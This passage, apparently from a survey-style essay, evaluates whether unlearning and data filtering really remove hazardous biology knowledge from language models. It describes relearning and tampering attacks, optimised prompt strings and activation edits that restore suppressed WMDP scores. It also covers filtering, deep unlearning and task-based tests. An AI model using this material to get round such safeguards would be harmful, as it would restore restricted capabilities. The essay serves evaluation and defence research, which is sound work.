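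Testing on independent facts avoids the weakness of counting relearning steps, and it lets the tester train the model on much more data without teaching it the test answers. Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on 628 items at a time and test it on another 157.

They used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on text to be kept, and training on wrong answers. The forgetting used ordinary prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple choice. They report the result as

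$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the model kept its general abilities. These facts included part of WMDP, which Deeb and Roger had cut from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing overlapping ones. The rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scores 70% (an invented figure), a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 36%, while a rate of 88% still means that about 81% of the accuracy above chance has come back.

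Unlearning can fail even when developers don't hold it back to protect the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's score on questions it was still supposed to answer had fallen to 25%. This badly damaged the model, but the supposedly forgotten dates still came back after retraining.

Two controls make these results more convincing than most. Both use random birth years for random names, which no model can work out. A model that had never seen the birthdays was retrained on some of them and then scored at most 31.2% on the rest. That is about 49 of 157 questions, where guessing would get about 39 right. Since this was the best result, it shows that learning some of the birthdays helped little or not at all with the others.

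For the opposite control, Deeb and Roger built a model that still contained the birthdays after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which left the first half intact. The score on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining. Together, the two controls show that the test can distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge.

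The birthdays also produced the one result in favour of unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the three methods in the ordinary way, RMU again failed, but the recovery rate for the other two was under 35%. Because the model had known nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low means its answers were close to guessing. They suspect that fine-tuned facts are stored more shallowly and are easier to remove. If so, tests on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training.

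In an earlier version of the data, which contained a few duplicate names, the birthdays did seem to come back. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for the two methods. Small leaks between the two groups of facts can therefore change the conclusion.

Deeb and Roger state two limits of the method. If the facts were still in the model but each was hidden separately, retraining on some would not bring back the rest, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, which can't be split into independent halves because practice on one half improves the other.

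### Eight methods and eleven attacks

The failures so far could be peculiar to a few methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and put each result through eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself, by disturbing its activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it. The scores, in per cent, were:

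| Method | Biology, before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
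| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 |

A method's score before attack does not predict its score after tampering. ELM has the lowest score before attack, 24%, and the highest afterward, 71%, which is the same as the untouched model gets under the same attacks. Across the eight methods, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.16, which is negligible for so few cases. A developer who chose the method with the lowest WMDP score before attack would have chosen the one whose forgetting was most fully reversed.

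Che and colleagues also combine forgetting and general ability into one figure, where 1 means perfect unlearning. Representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking, gets 0.96, but tampering still brings the model's biology score back to 66%. All the fine-tuning in the study took 16 steps or fewer, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

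The exception is TAR, which trains a model specifically to resist tampering. The treated model ended at 36%, but it could hardly hold a conversation. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original, and Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for that reason. A model with damaged language ability may do badly on any exam, before or after an attack.

Tampering raised the untouched model's score by one point, so the attacks add little to what a model can do when it already has the knowledge. This comparison is only a partial control because it doesn't measure how much the attacks would teach a model that lacks the knowledge.

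Tampering tests are also useful for models whose weights stay private. Che and colleagues tested 65 model versions, counting several stages of each method. For 64 of them, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then tried its own private prompt attack, and the pattern held for 60 of the 65. A company can't try every prompt that users might think of, but it can fine-tune its own model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what prompting might recover.

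### Claims of better resistance

*TamperBench* (2026) counts dozens of proposed defences against tampering and offers a common set of attacks for comparing them. This is badly needed because testers otherwise choose how strong their attacks are. For example, they choose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a defence may block fine-tuning at one rate but fail at another.

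RepNoise is meant to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult. Its developers gave Deeb and Roger a model treated with it, and Deeb and Roger retrained that model on some of the facts, trying many learning rates and different lengths of training. At the best of these settings, it did as well on the other facts as the original model did after the same retraining. If they had tried only a few settings, they might have reported that the defence worked.

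Anyone who claims that a model resists relearning should therefore report how widely they searched for a way to restore the knowledge. The same caution applies to *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, in which fifty steps of training on related text failed to bring back a planted secret. That result is encouraging, but a different learning rate or a longer run might have recovered the secret.

### Does the test put the knowledge in?

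Feng and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that many recovery tests supply the information they claim to find. Their first example is TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on some of them. Its accuracy on questions about *other* authors improved significantly. Phi-1.5 could not have known these people, so it must have learned something about how such questions and answers tend to go. Part of what looks like revived knowledge in a relearning test on TOFU may be the same effect, at least when the test is multiple choice. (A model that writes out an unusual name unaided is harder to explain in this way.)

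Prompts can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues had used an optimised string of up to 100 tokens, placed before each question, to raise RMU's score to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information 55% of the answers would take, at two bits for a choice among four:

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string consists of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, so it can hold

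$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The string could therefore, in principle, hold the answers. As support, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to optimise a string. Placing this string in front of the questions raised the score of the original Llama model, which had not memorised them, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

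The calculation gives the amount of information the string could hold, not what it does hold. Łucki and colleagues optimised their string on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. It is hard to see how the string could have picked up the answers to more than a thousand other questions. The Llama experiment is more worrying, but the string may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had. A second string, optimised without the memorised answers, would distinguish between the two explanations.

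Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and testers should publish the limit they set. The second, awareness of the downstream task, is that tests should reflect how people will use the model.

The second principle weakens the published results more. With the optimised string, the RMU model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. After fine-tuning, the treated models returned to about the original model's level when scored by letters, but often didn't when scored by the probability of the answer's full text. NPO models recovered least on that second measure. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that the strings that restored the highest scores did not always restore the ability to converse, so a model can regain its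 exam score without regaining the ability to explain the answers.

### Which results survive

The worry about injection doesn't apply to Łucki and colleagues' activation edit. The edit removes one average pattern per layer. That pattern is the same for every question and wasn't fitted to the answers, so removing it can't supply the knowledge of which of four options is right.

The evidence from the ten harmless samples also holds up. They raised RMU's score by 31.7 points, or about 400 questions, and ten samples of general biology can't contain 400 answers about hazardous biology. (Feng and colleagues misreport this evidence. They cite 62.4% after five samples from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues' table lists that figure for five samples from the *forget* set.) Some of the gain may have been exam technique, which RMU had disrupted along with the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues'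 filtered models score around 40% on the same questions, so a rise from 30% to 40% could happen without any hazardous knowledge. The rise from 40% to more than 60% is much harder to explain that way, even allowing for the differences between the models.

Deeb and Roger's result handles injection best, because they designed the experiment around that problem and have a control showing that the design worked for the birthdays. For the facts from original training, they had no model that had never learned them and relied on choosing unrelated facts. All their tests were multiple choice, so the objection about formats still applies.

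The optimised string is the weakest evidence of the group, mainly because its effect disappears when the model has to answer in words. Che and colleagues' results fall in between. Some of their fine-tuning used papers from the forget corpus, which includes sources of the exam questions, but with at most 128 examples, the model could have learned only a small part of what came back.

The surviving results show that RMU and several similar methods leave most of the measured knowledge in the weights. They don't show that every method does, or that a model whose score recovers can always give the restricted help again.

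### Models that never read the documents

Most of these experiments lack a model that never learned the hazardous material but is otherwise ordinary. O'Brien and colleagues built several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, by filtering the training data.

The filter relies on a list of 6,178 terms. A language model compiled the list by extracting technical terms from about 15,000 hazardous papers in WMDP's biology corpus and then checking that each was relevant to the subject. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even when a second model rechecked every flagged document, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

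O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from WMDP's forget corpus. The models were substantially resistant to this training, and O'Brien and colleagues report that the resistance lasted more than ten times longer than with existing methods applied to a finished model.

Feng and colleagues' objection strengthens this result. Because the forget corpus includes sources of the exam questions, the fine-tuning injected about as much relevant information as any test could. Injecting information can only make lost knowledge seem to return, so it can't explain why a score stays low.

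O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance has limits. The 305 million fine-tuning tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data. The fine-tuning took less than a day, and an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing time, since even the milder material in WMDP was costly to put together and more dangerous material would take rarer expertise, but this is a guess they did not test. Their models were also weak by current standards, because they stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the biology exam.

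O'Brien and colleagues also had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers to make them false, hoping that training on the false versions would make the filtered models harder to teach. Instead, the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, a model's score can rise after fine-tuning without the model learning or relearning any true facts.

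### When the facts are in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well the filtered models could use missing facts supplied in the prompt. They had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts in the forget corpus, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. They tested the filtered models twice, once with only the questions and once with the abstracts as well.

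When given the abstracts, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. So a model that lacks the facts can still be useful to someone who has the documents. But this test only required finding answers in a technical passage, and the help that developers worry about may require planning and troubleshooting over many steps.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could also search for the documents and read them without a model, so the model might add little. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users a model connected to a database of the missing facts, and give everyone else the same model without the database.

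### Two models with similar first scores

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model. The comparison is unusually fair because the circuit-broken and filtered models have the same design and received the same amount of training. Their scores on the corrected versions of the WMDP biology exam were close, with the circuit-broken model slightly ahead on multiple choice.

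They then fine-tuned all the models on Wikipedia articles, which have almost nothing to do with weapons. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its biology score, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles gave every model the same information, so the circuit-broken model's recovery came from hidden knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

Putting the abstracts in the prompt reversed the difference. The filtered models could use the facts in the abstracts, even though they lacked the knowledge themselves. The circuit-broken model held the knowledge but couldn't use it, and it mostly failed to find an answer even when it was in the prompt.

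This experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can get the same score whether it has lost the knowledge or only suppresses it. Someone who saw only the first multiple-choice scores might reasonably have chosen circuit breaking, which would be a serious mistake for a model with public weights. Circuit breaking might be the better choice for a company that keeps its weights private and connects its model to a search engine. Developers can also combine it with filtering, which resisted prompts and disturbed activations better than filtering alone. The combination still failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts.

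### How far a recovery test moves the odds

In the invented example from the previous section, an observer gave removal a probability of 20%, and a low WMDP score raised this only to about 21%. A good recovery test does much more. Suppose that a model from which the knowledge is really gone would keep its low score under the test with probability 0.80 (it might fail because the test teaches a little). Suppose that a model with suppressed knowledge would do so with probability 0.10. The result is then eight times likelier under removal, and from the same starting point of 20%,

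$$P(\text{removal} \mid \text{score stays low}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.10 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 0.67.$$

If the score comes back instead, the probability of removal falls to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.20}{0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.04}{0.76} \approx 0.05.$$

The result again depends most on the chance that suppressed knowledge goes undetected. Setting that chance at 0.10 assumes a thorough search. If the testers tried only one learning rate and half of all suppressed models would pass, a low score after the push would raise the 20% probability to only about 29%. A low score is also weaker evidence if developers adjust their methods until the model passes a recovery test they know about, which is how the original WMDP score lost much of its value.

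Results from several tests can be multiplied together only if the tests are independent. Two independent tests of the same quality would multiply the odds of removal relative to suppression by 64, raising the probability of removal from 20% to 94%. But the tests in use are far from independent. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns account for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked. A model that withstands one attack will therefore often withstand similar ones for the same reason, and each additional result multiplies the odds by much less than eight.

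## Do human subject labels match what a skill depends on?

A recovery test can show, at most, that a model has lost the material its developers classified under the restricted subject. Whether the model has also lost the skill depends on how well that classification matches what the skill requires. Unlearning and filtering by topic both assume that the material people label "biosecurity" is stored together in a model, can be removed as a unit, and is what someone seeking dangerous help would need.

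Removing a subject from a model can take out material that a skill doesn't need and leave in material that it does. Suppose a developer tried to remove the ability to rescue a failed loaf by removing everything that a library shelves under baking. The model would lose the history of the croissant, which is irrelevant to that skill. It would keep the material on yeast shelved under biology and on heat shelved under physics, along with the habit of asking what changed since the last good batch, which doesn't belong to any subject. Researchers have run into both problems.

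### Damage to neighbouring subjects

MMLU, the general knowledge test, has separate sections for virology and college biology, and for computer security and college computer science. Li and colleagues reported all four before and after RMU, in per cent:

| Model | Virology | College biology | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
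| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

By the know-or-guess formula, Zephyr's knowledge of the virology answers fell from about 37% to about 1%, and its knowledge of the college biology answers fell from 57% to 51%. The virology section is an ordinary student exam, yet after RMU, Zephyr and Yi scored lower on it than on WMDP's biology questions, where they got 31.2% and 30.7%. Shortcuts in WMDP may explain that gap, but RMU clearly impaired harmless virology knowledge too, and Li and colleagues say it "unlearns too much".

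They trace the problem to the Wikipedia text that RMU used to protect other knowledge, which gave the method little information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. The harmless biology papers they had collected but not used would also have given only a crude boundary, because they built that collection by leaving out papers that matched keywords for the exam's topics. A harmless paper on a listed virus could easily have been excluded along with the dangerous ones.

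The damage doesn't always follow the lines that people draw between subjects. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove three harmless subjects from Zephyr, with textbooks as the forget corpus, and tested a neighbouring subject each time:

| Subject removed | Score on that subject (%) | Neighbour | Score on the neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
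| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

Guessing earns 25%, so only the part of each score above 25% counts. Jurisprudence lost about three quarters of that margin, mathematics more than half, and econometrics about a fifth. Jurisprudence and econometrics are close together on a university's list of courses, but jurisprudence questions are written in the language of law, while much of econometrics is statistics. Li and colleagues describe the change in mathematics as small, but the raw score fell little only because Zephyr was already so poor at mathematics.

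Shared vocabulary would explain this pattern better than shared hazard or shared facts. It would also fit the earlier experiment in which the term "SARS-CoV-2" spoiled answers to unrelated questions. Some of the virology knowledge that seems lost may therefore still be in the weights, though a medical student who asks about influenza gets a bad answer either way.

### What a topic filter throws out

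Data filtering has the same problem with boundaries, though published results make it harder to see. O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on general abilities when they filtered their training data, and their checks included high-school and college biology. They left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics sections because they overlap so much with WMDP's topics. That is reasonable, since a lower score on those sections might be partly intended. But RMU's damage in biology was mostly to virology, so the check omits the subject that a filter would be most likely to harm.

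Random samples of the documents discarded from the final stage of training include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a report on immune cells that attack transplanted lungs. Others are a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting code from copying, and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled because of COVID-19. All of these had been through the second model, which was meant to restore harmless documents caught by the keyword filter. The basketball article doesn't matter, but losing a large part of the literature on immune disease might weaken the model considerably, and a general exam could easily fail to detect that.

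How much text counts as the subject also depends on how the filter is set. The keyword filter alone discarded 9.36% of the documents in the last stage of training. When the second model checked those documents and discarded only those it gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous, the share fell to 4.96%. With a 50% cut-off, it was 2.02%. The documents themselves don't determine which share is right. O'Brien and colleagues chose the 1% cut-off because it removed roughly 5% of the text, and they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

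Discarding 4.96% of the text at this stage instead of 9.36% made little difference to the exam scores. The score on the 868 robust multiple-choice questions went from 35.4% to 34.0%, and the score on the fill-in questions went from 24.4% to 26.8%. So nearly half of the text that the stricter filter discarded at this stage contributed little or nothing to what WMDP measures. It might still have contributed to a skill, but we can't tell from the exam.

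### Deducing a fact from the ones that remain

Removal by topic can also leave a fact within easy reach. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. A model knows three facts:

- $t$: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- $a$: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- $b$: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

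A developer makes the model forget $t$. Anyone can now ask for $a$ and $b$ and apply a rule about families:

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. With Camila as X, Xavier as Z and Wyatt as Y, this rule recovers the forgotten fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. The deduction is likely but not certain, because Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother. The model need not do any reasoning, because the person asking can do it.

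Wu and colleagues say that a method has *deeply* unlearned a fact $k$ only if nobody could deduce it from what is left:

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

$K$ is everything the model knew, $U$ is what the method removed and $R$ is the set of rules. $\Omega$ is the deductive closure, meaning the remaining facts plus everything that follows from them by applying the rules repeatedly. In the example, removing $t$ alone fails the test, but removing $t$ with either $a$ or $b$ passes. These two pairs are the minimal sets, the smallest removals that work. If the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, $a$ follows from that fact, so a developer who chose to remove $a$ has to remove it too.

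The paper scores a method by its recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knows. A method that removes only $t$ has a recall of 1/2. If the model knew 700 facts and a method removed $t$, $a$ and 140 others, the method's recall would be 1 and its accuracy would be $558/698 \approx 0.80$.

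Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules. They taught all the facts to four language models, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a single target fact with little other damage. Deep unlearning was harder, because hiding one relationship can require removing more than ten facts. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result, gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, had an average accuracy of 0.77 once recall was at least 0.8. At that accuracy, hiding one relationship also erased roughly 160 facts that the model should have kept. Even a recall of 0.8 may not be enough, since the model can still deduce the relationship if the right facts are among the fifth left in place.

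The losses were again uneven. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, but only about 60% of those about family relationships. The method damaged facts of the same kind as the target but could leave intact the particular facts from which the target can be deduced, which is a problem for anybody who relies on a subject label.

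The benchmark may exaggerate the difficulty somewhat. One of its rules counts a daughter's husband as one's own child, which adds deductions that don't hold in real families. It also tests methods without the separate text that usually reduces damage to other knowledge. In one way, though, the benchmark is easier than real cases. All 48 rules are written down, so a developer could in principle work out what to remove, whereas nobody has such a list for biology or hacking.

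### Hints and supplied facts

A model may also work out a missing fact during training, from documents that never state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and various known cities. No training example named the city or its country. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which of the two is right. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

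After fine-tuning on about 5,000 such statements for each of five hidden cities, the model could often say, without writing out any reasoning, that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people eat there. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, also without written reasoning, essentially failed. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had combined the hints during training, where nobody could have observed it.

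The result matters for filtering because a filter looks for documents that contain the unwanted material, and here no document did. It does not show that a filtered model would rediscover hazardous biology. The training statements were all about the same few cities, whereas hints in ordinary text are sparse and mixed with unrelated material. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly when small models have to learn complicated structures, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions they tried. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave both models. Both models are now old, so GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is more informative than the failures.

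O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. Their filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the fill-in questions, but should have scored higher if they had inferred many of the missing answers from the remaining 90% or so of the text. However, the models were small, and many WMDP questions ask for arbitrary details that are hard to infer from anything else, such as which mutation turned up in a certain experiment. General principles are easier to infer, and they may matter more to somebody whose experiment has gone wrong.

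The simplest way to return a fact to a model is to put it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "ununlearning" and argues that unlearning therefore can't control what a model produces without a further filter on content. The filtered models' success with papers in the prompt, described in the previous section, supports this argument. Those models relied on their ability to read a technical passage, which belongs to no hazardous subject and which a developer couldn't remove without ruining the model.

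### One definition for the filter and the test

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* and the exam used to test it come from the same source. WMDP's forget corpus includes the papers its biology questions are based on. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from that corpus, trained the second model on its papers, and used the corpus again for the retraining and for the test with abstracts in the prompt.

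The corpus may cover only part of the knowledge an attacker needs. The filter removes that part, the exam tests it, and the retraining is meant to restore it, so the results would be the same whether the corpus left out nothing or a great deal. It probably leaves something out, since the question writers deliberately avoided some steps of an attack and withheld the most sensitive questions. The filter might still catch documents about those steps if they use enough of the listed terms, but no published score measures how often that happens.

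The experiment tested whether filtering can make a model lastingly ignorant of a chosen body of text, so it was reasonable for the filter and the test to share a definition. Testing on different text would have made the result harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer would have to define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour with care. "We do not confront this challenge here", they write, and they take the WMDP score as their target instead. The low score therefore doesn't show that the boundary was in the right place.

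A better check would need a second group of experts who had seen neither the corpus nor the keywords. They would work out what an attacker has to do and what that requires, then write questions about those requirements. If the filtered model did as badly on these questions as on WMDP, that would be evidence that the label matches what the skill depends on, because the result could have been different. The 122 withheld questions don't provide this check because they came from the same writing process as the rest.

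### Letting the model help to draw the boundary

Some methods leave part of the sorting to the training process or to the model's own internal structure. Gradient routing, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) in a paper of that name, controls *where* in the network a model learns from each piece of text. In ordinary training every passage can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask:

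$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ the size of the training step, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$ the direction in which the loss on passage $x$ rises fastest, and $m(x)$ the mask, a list of one number per weight, in the simplest case 0 or 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. For a passage labelled as hazardous, the mask is 1 for a reserved group of weights and 0 elsewhere, so the passage can change only that group. After training, the developer deletes the reserved group.

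A partial set of labels can be enough, because training can extend the boundary from the labelled examples to similar hazardous text that nobody labelled. If the reserved weights have already learned to predict text about a certain virus, they are active when the model trains on an unlabelled article about it. They already predict much of the article, so there is less left for the other weights to learn. Some of what is new in the article also goes into the reserved group. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

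Filtering has no later step to correct for the hazardous documents it misses. If a training corpus held 100,000 hazardous documents (an invented figure) and the filter caught 98% of them, as the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* did, the model would still learn from the other 2,000.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into a method for knowledge localisation, focusing on what happens when some labels are wrong. They removed one language from a small model trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method balanced forgetting and general ability better than filtering did. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took about seven times as many steps as after RMU. This is encouraging for removal, though the models were small.

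People still choose the subject and label the first examples, and in the Wikipedia experiment they also judged success by how well the model predicted biology articles. Training corrects mistakes in applying the label, but it can't correct a label that doesn't fit the skill. Absorption also depends on resemblance, so harmless text that resembles the labelled examples may end up in the reserved weights and be deleted with them. If troubleshooting depends partly on habits of reasoning that a model learns from car repair forums, those habits stay in the ordinary weights.

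Sparse autoencoders start from a model that already exists. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a pattern, or feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for all text. Training penalises using many features at once, so most $f_i$ are zero for any given token. The network learns the features without human labels, and people name each one afterwards by looking at the text that activates it.

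None of these methods comes closer than this one to showing how the model itself divides up a subject, and the results fit human labels poorly. For example, the answer to Farrell and colleagues' question about bats depended on a feature for evolution and natural selection, and no developer would list natural selection as a restricted subject.

Farrell and colleagues found that suppressing single features did little harm outside biology. Suppressing many at once covered more of WMDP, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. Setting the features to zero, as one would expect to do to remove knowledge, didn't work. They had to push the features to negative values, which looks more like interference than removal. They also still needed human labels to choose the features, since a feature counts as relevant only because it responds to biosecurity text or changes answers to biosecurity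 questions.

### The case for keeping subject labels

Topic labels still have some use. Filtering by topic lowered the score and kept it low through much longer retraining than other methods could withstand. That would not have happened if the labels were unrelated to how knowledge is spread over documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found them no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They hypothesize that their own filtering worked because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of the sources. They suggest that a model can pick up a tendency to be rude or to comply with bad requests almost anywhere, because such tendencies require no precise knowledge.

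A skill such as troubleshooting lies somewhere between the two, since it needs some rare facts and a lot of ordinary reasoning. A defender of topic labels can fairly argue that if the skill needs both rare fact A and common ability B, removing A is enough to disable it. Removing the labelled material could then work even if the labels miss most of what the skill depends on. The argument holds as long as A is indispensable and nobody can work it out or look it up. An average over 1,273 questions doesn't show whether the removed material included any such fact.

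The other argument for human labels is that hazard depends partly on how people use the knowledge. WMDP has 228 questions on viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells. Doctors use them in gene therapy. Li and colleagues included the topic because they judged that wide public access to this knowledge would bring little benefit and could do harm. That judgement is open to dispute, but they could not have derived it from a mask or feature, because the same facts are useful to both doctors and attackers.

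Harmful knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues think a model could lose the history of weapons programmes without becoming noticeably worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures, but they expect most cybersecurity knowledge to be as useful for defence as for attack. They therefore consider the biology questions a better guide than the cyber questions to what a developer should remove, although both can be used to measure what a model knows.

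When removing everything under a label also removes useful knowledge, a company that keeps its weights private can limit the loss by offering two versions. Li and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned model and reserving the original for virologists, security professionals and others whose identity and purpose the company has checked. With published weights, everybody gets the same model. A hospital that downloaded a filtered model would find the same gaps in its virology knowledge as an attacker would, and they would be just as hard to fill by retraining. The hospital's best option would be to put the missing papers in the prompt, but an attacker who had the papers could do the same.

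## How would a test of the skill itself differ?

Using a subject label means guessing what knowledge a skill requires. A task-based test avoids this guess by giving the model a task and checking whether it succeeds. To find out whether a model can rescue a failed loaf, a tester would describe the loaf and how someone made it, then ask for a fix that works, whichever subjects it draws on. If a developer has removed the wrong material, the tester will see that the model can still do the task.

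Success on a task is easy to interpret. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do so, whatever it scored on an exam. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may have lacked time, tools or willingness rather than skill. How much a failure means depends on what testers count as success, which tools they allow, how many attempts they give and how hard they try to get the model's best performance.

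### Questions about work that went wrong

Some tests of skill are still question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, asks about laboratory methods and failed experiments, which are practical problems whose answers are hard to look up. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on WMDP's four-choice questions, so the VCT must be scored differently, and percentages on the two tests aren't comparable.

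The expert baseline makes a score more useful. A WMDP score of 60% gives little idea of whether a model could help anybody in a laboratory, whereas a model that scores above 21.1% on the VCT's text questions has done better than virology experts at practical virology problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places its model among the strongest on this test, but treats the result as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, separate from the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The questions are recognisably about virology, so a topic filter could produce a low score on the VCT as easily as on WMDP.

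The protocol tasks in LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for biology research, asked the model to find an error introduced into a laboratory protocol and gave it a choice of answers. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with 125 tasks that the model must answer in its own words. An expert introduces an error that would definitely spoil the experiment, such as a changed incubation temperature, describes the bad result and asks for the cause. Some tasks supply the whole published protocol as a PDF. The model may name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, and a long enough list would often include the right one by luck.

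Current models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench across the kinds of task that both cover. The drop can't all be due to the missing answer options, since the new tasks also involve longer documents and more searching. The questions about scientific figures separate some of these effects. Laurent and colleagues found that models did best when given the figure, worse when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper themselves. So a model can read figures well and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know which paper to open.

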